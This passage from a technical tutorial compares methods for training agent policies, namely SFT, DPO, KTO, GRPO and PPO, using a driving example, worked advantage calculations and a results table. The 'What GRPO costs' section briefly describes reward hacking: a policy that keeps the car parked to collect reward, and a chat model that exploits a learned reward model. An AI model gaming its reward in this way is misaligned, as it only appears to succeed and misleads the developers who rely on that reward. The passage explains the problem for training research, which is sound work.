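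SSPO would be a poor choice for clean laps because it marks unlabelled actions as bad when they have low probability under the policy, even though all of them are good. If the policy rarely goes right, the driver's right-hand passes are likely to score below the threshold, and training would then suppress the examples the policy most needs to learn from.

### Scoring groups of attempts with GRPO

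A simulator or an automatic checker lets the policy find its own mistakes. GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and scores each one. As Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, describe its usual form for agents, each attempt receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Every token that the policy wrote in that attempt shares the same advantage. Training then maximises

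$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $|a_i|$ is the number of tokens in the attempt and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far beyond $1 \pm \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Developers often add a penalty for drift from the reference policy.

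Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the fork and one crashes, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.58 and the crash has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes the crash less likely and treats left-hand and right-hand successes the same.

If all four attempts succeed, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and every advantage is zero, so the group produces no reward-driven update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. A developer who made a preference pair from the same four attempts would have to label a successful attempt as rejected, and the update would push the policy away from it.

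This protection depends on the reward. If the engineer scores attempts by speed, with rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the advantages are again 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a slightly slower lap receives the same penalty as a crash. If the right-hand route is always slightly slower, GRPO will suppress it much as DPO suppresses an equal negative. Using a pass-or-fail reward or leaving out the division avoids this.

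### What GRPO costs

Many GRPO groups produce no update because every attempt succeeds. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, 66% of groups of four contain no failure, and this rises to 96% at a success rate of 99%. Groups of 16 reduce these figures to 19% and 85% but need four times as many attempts. A group in which every attempt fails also produces no update, so GRPO can't start learning a task until the policy sometimes succeeds.

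Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues used 256 attempts per training step for an online-shopping task, with 16 for each request, so each step covered only 16 requests. Over 200 steps, that comes to about 51,000 attempts.

The policy may also learn to exploit the reward. If the engineer rewards every attempt that doesn't crash, the policy can get full reward by keeping the car parked. Learned reward models are harder to inspect than a simple rule like this. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues used one to train a chat model on fresh samples, the version trained on both accepted and rejected answers improved fastest, then began to exploit the reward model and did worse in an independent comparison. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that GRPO's divergence from the reference policy kept growing in a chat experiment. The paper interprets this as over-optimisation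 of the reward, though a policy can also drift from its reference while really improving.

Training can also collapse on long tasks. Li and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, which trains a second model, the critic, to predict future reward. They tested both methods on online shopping and Sokoban, a gridworld puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible. The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

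| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, per token | PPO, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Shopping, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Shopping, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On the shopping task with reasoning, neither removing the division by the standard deviation nor removing the penalty for drift prevented the collapse. Using more distinct requests in each batch only delayed it. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the single advantage shared by all turns and the high variance of group averages. As with a rejected trajectory in DPO, one mistake in a failed attempt counts against all its actions, so training also makes sound actions less likely if they appear only in that attempt.

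PPO's critic can give each turn its own advantage, but the developer has to train the critic as a second model. Li and colleagues found that small changes to the learning rate of either the policy or the critic could make training unstable.

### Adding behaviour cloning to GRPO

Behaviour cloning adds the SFT loss on demonstrations to the GRPO objective. It mainly affects groups whose rewards are all equal. When every attempt succeeds, the SFT loss still pulls the policy towards the demonstrations, and when every attempt fails, the policy can copy the demonstrations until some attempts succeed.

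Demonstrations can also preserve alternatives that GRPO might lose. Suppose going left and going right both always succeed, but the policy already goes left more often. More of the successful attempts then go left, so left's logit rises faster and its lead can grow. Demonstrations of both routes counter this drift. They could also limit the kind of forgetting seen in the *Playpen* experiments, where GRPO erased much of SFT's gains on familiar games.

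There is little evidence for the combination, since *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* reports better robustness only in "some multi-turn settings". A strong imitation term also keeps the policy close to the driver's habits, so the policy will be slow to adopt a faster line that doesn't appear in any lap.

### Choosing a method for the driving policy

The engineer starts with two hundred clean laps and a simulator. She can take these steps in order. The thresholds are rough guides, and she should adjust them to how serious a crash would be.

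1. Train the policy by SFT on all the clean laps, including every route the driver used. Run 200 attempts and count the failures and the routes. If both are acceptable, stop.
2. If nobody can run or judge new attempts, stay with SFT and collect more laps, especially laps that begin from bad positions and show a recovery. Don't build preference pairs from the clean laps.
3. If the policy fails in more than about half of its attempts, add its successful attempts to the laps and repeat SFT.
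4. If it fails less often, replay the failures and look for the action that caused each one. Where another action from the same state succeeds much more often, the two form a valid pair. Use CPO, or DPO with an imitation term, and apply the imitation to all the clean laps.
5. If a judge can tell that an action was bad but no better action is available for that state, use KTO or the method of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, with the clean laps as good examples.
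6. If the simulator can score whole attempts but replays can't isolate the mistakes, use GRPO with behaviour cloning on the clean laps and a pass-or-fail reward. If training collapses, try PPO with an advantage for each turn.
7. If failures are too rare to fill the groups, start the attempts just before the places where the policy has crashed.

Suppose the policy completes 180 of the 200 attempts after SFT, and 14 of the 20 failures happen at the same bend. The engineer returns the car to its position just before that bend and finds that braking earlier gets it round 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the policy's late braking. She now has valid negatives for the bend and can train on pairs there in step 4.

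The other six failures are scattered, and no single action explains them. Six examples are too few to train on, so she runs more attempts from those parts of the track and uses GRPO with behaviour cloning if the failures recur. Left and right both succeed at the fork, so she makes no preference pair there and keeps both routes in the demonstrations.
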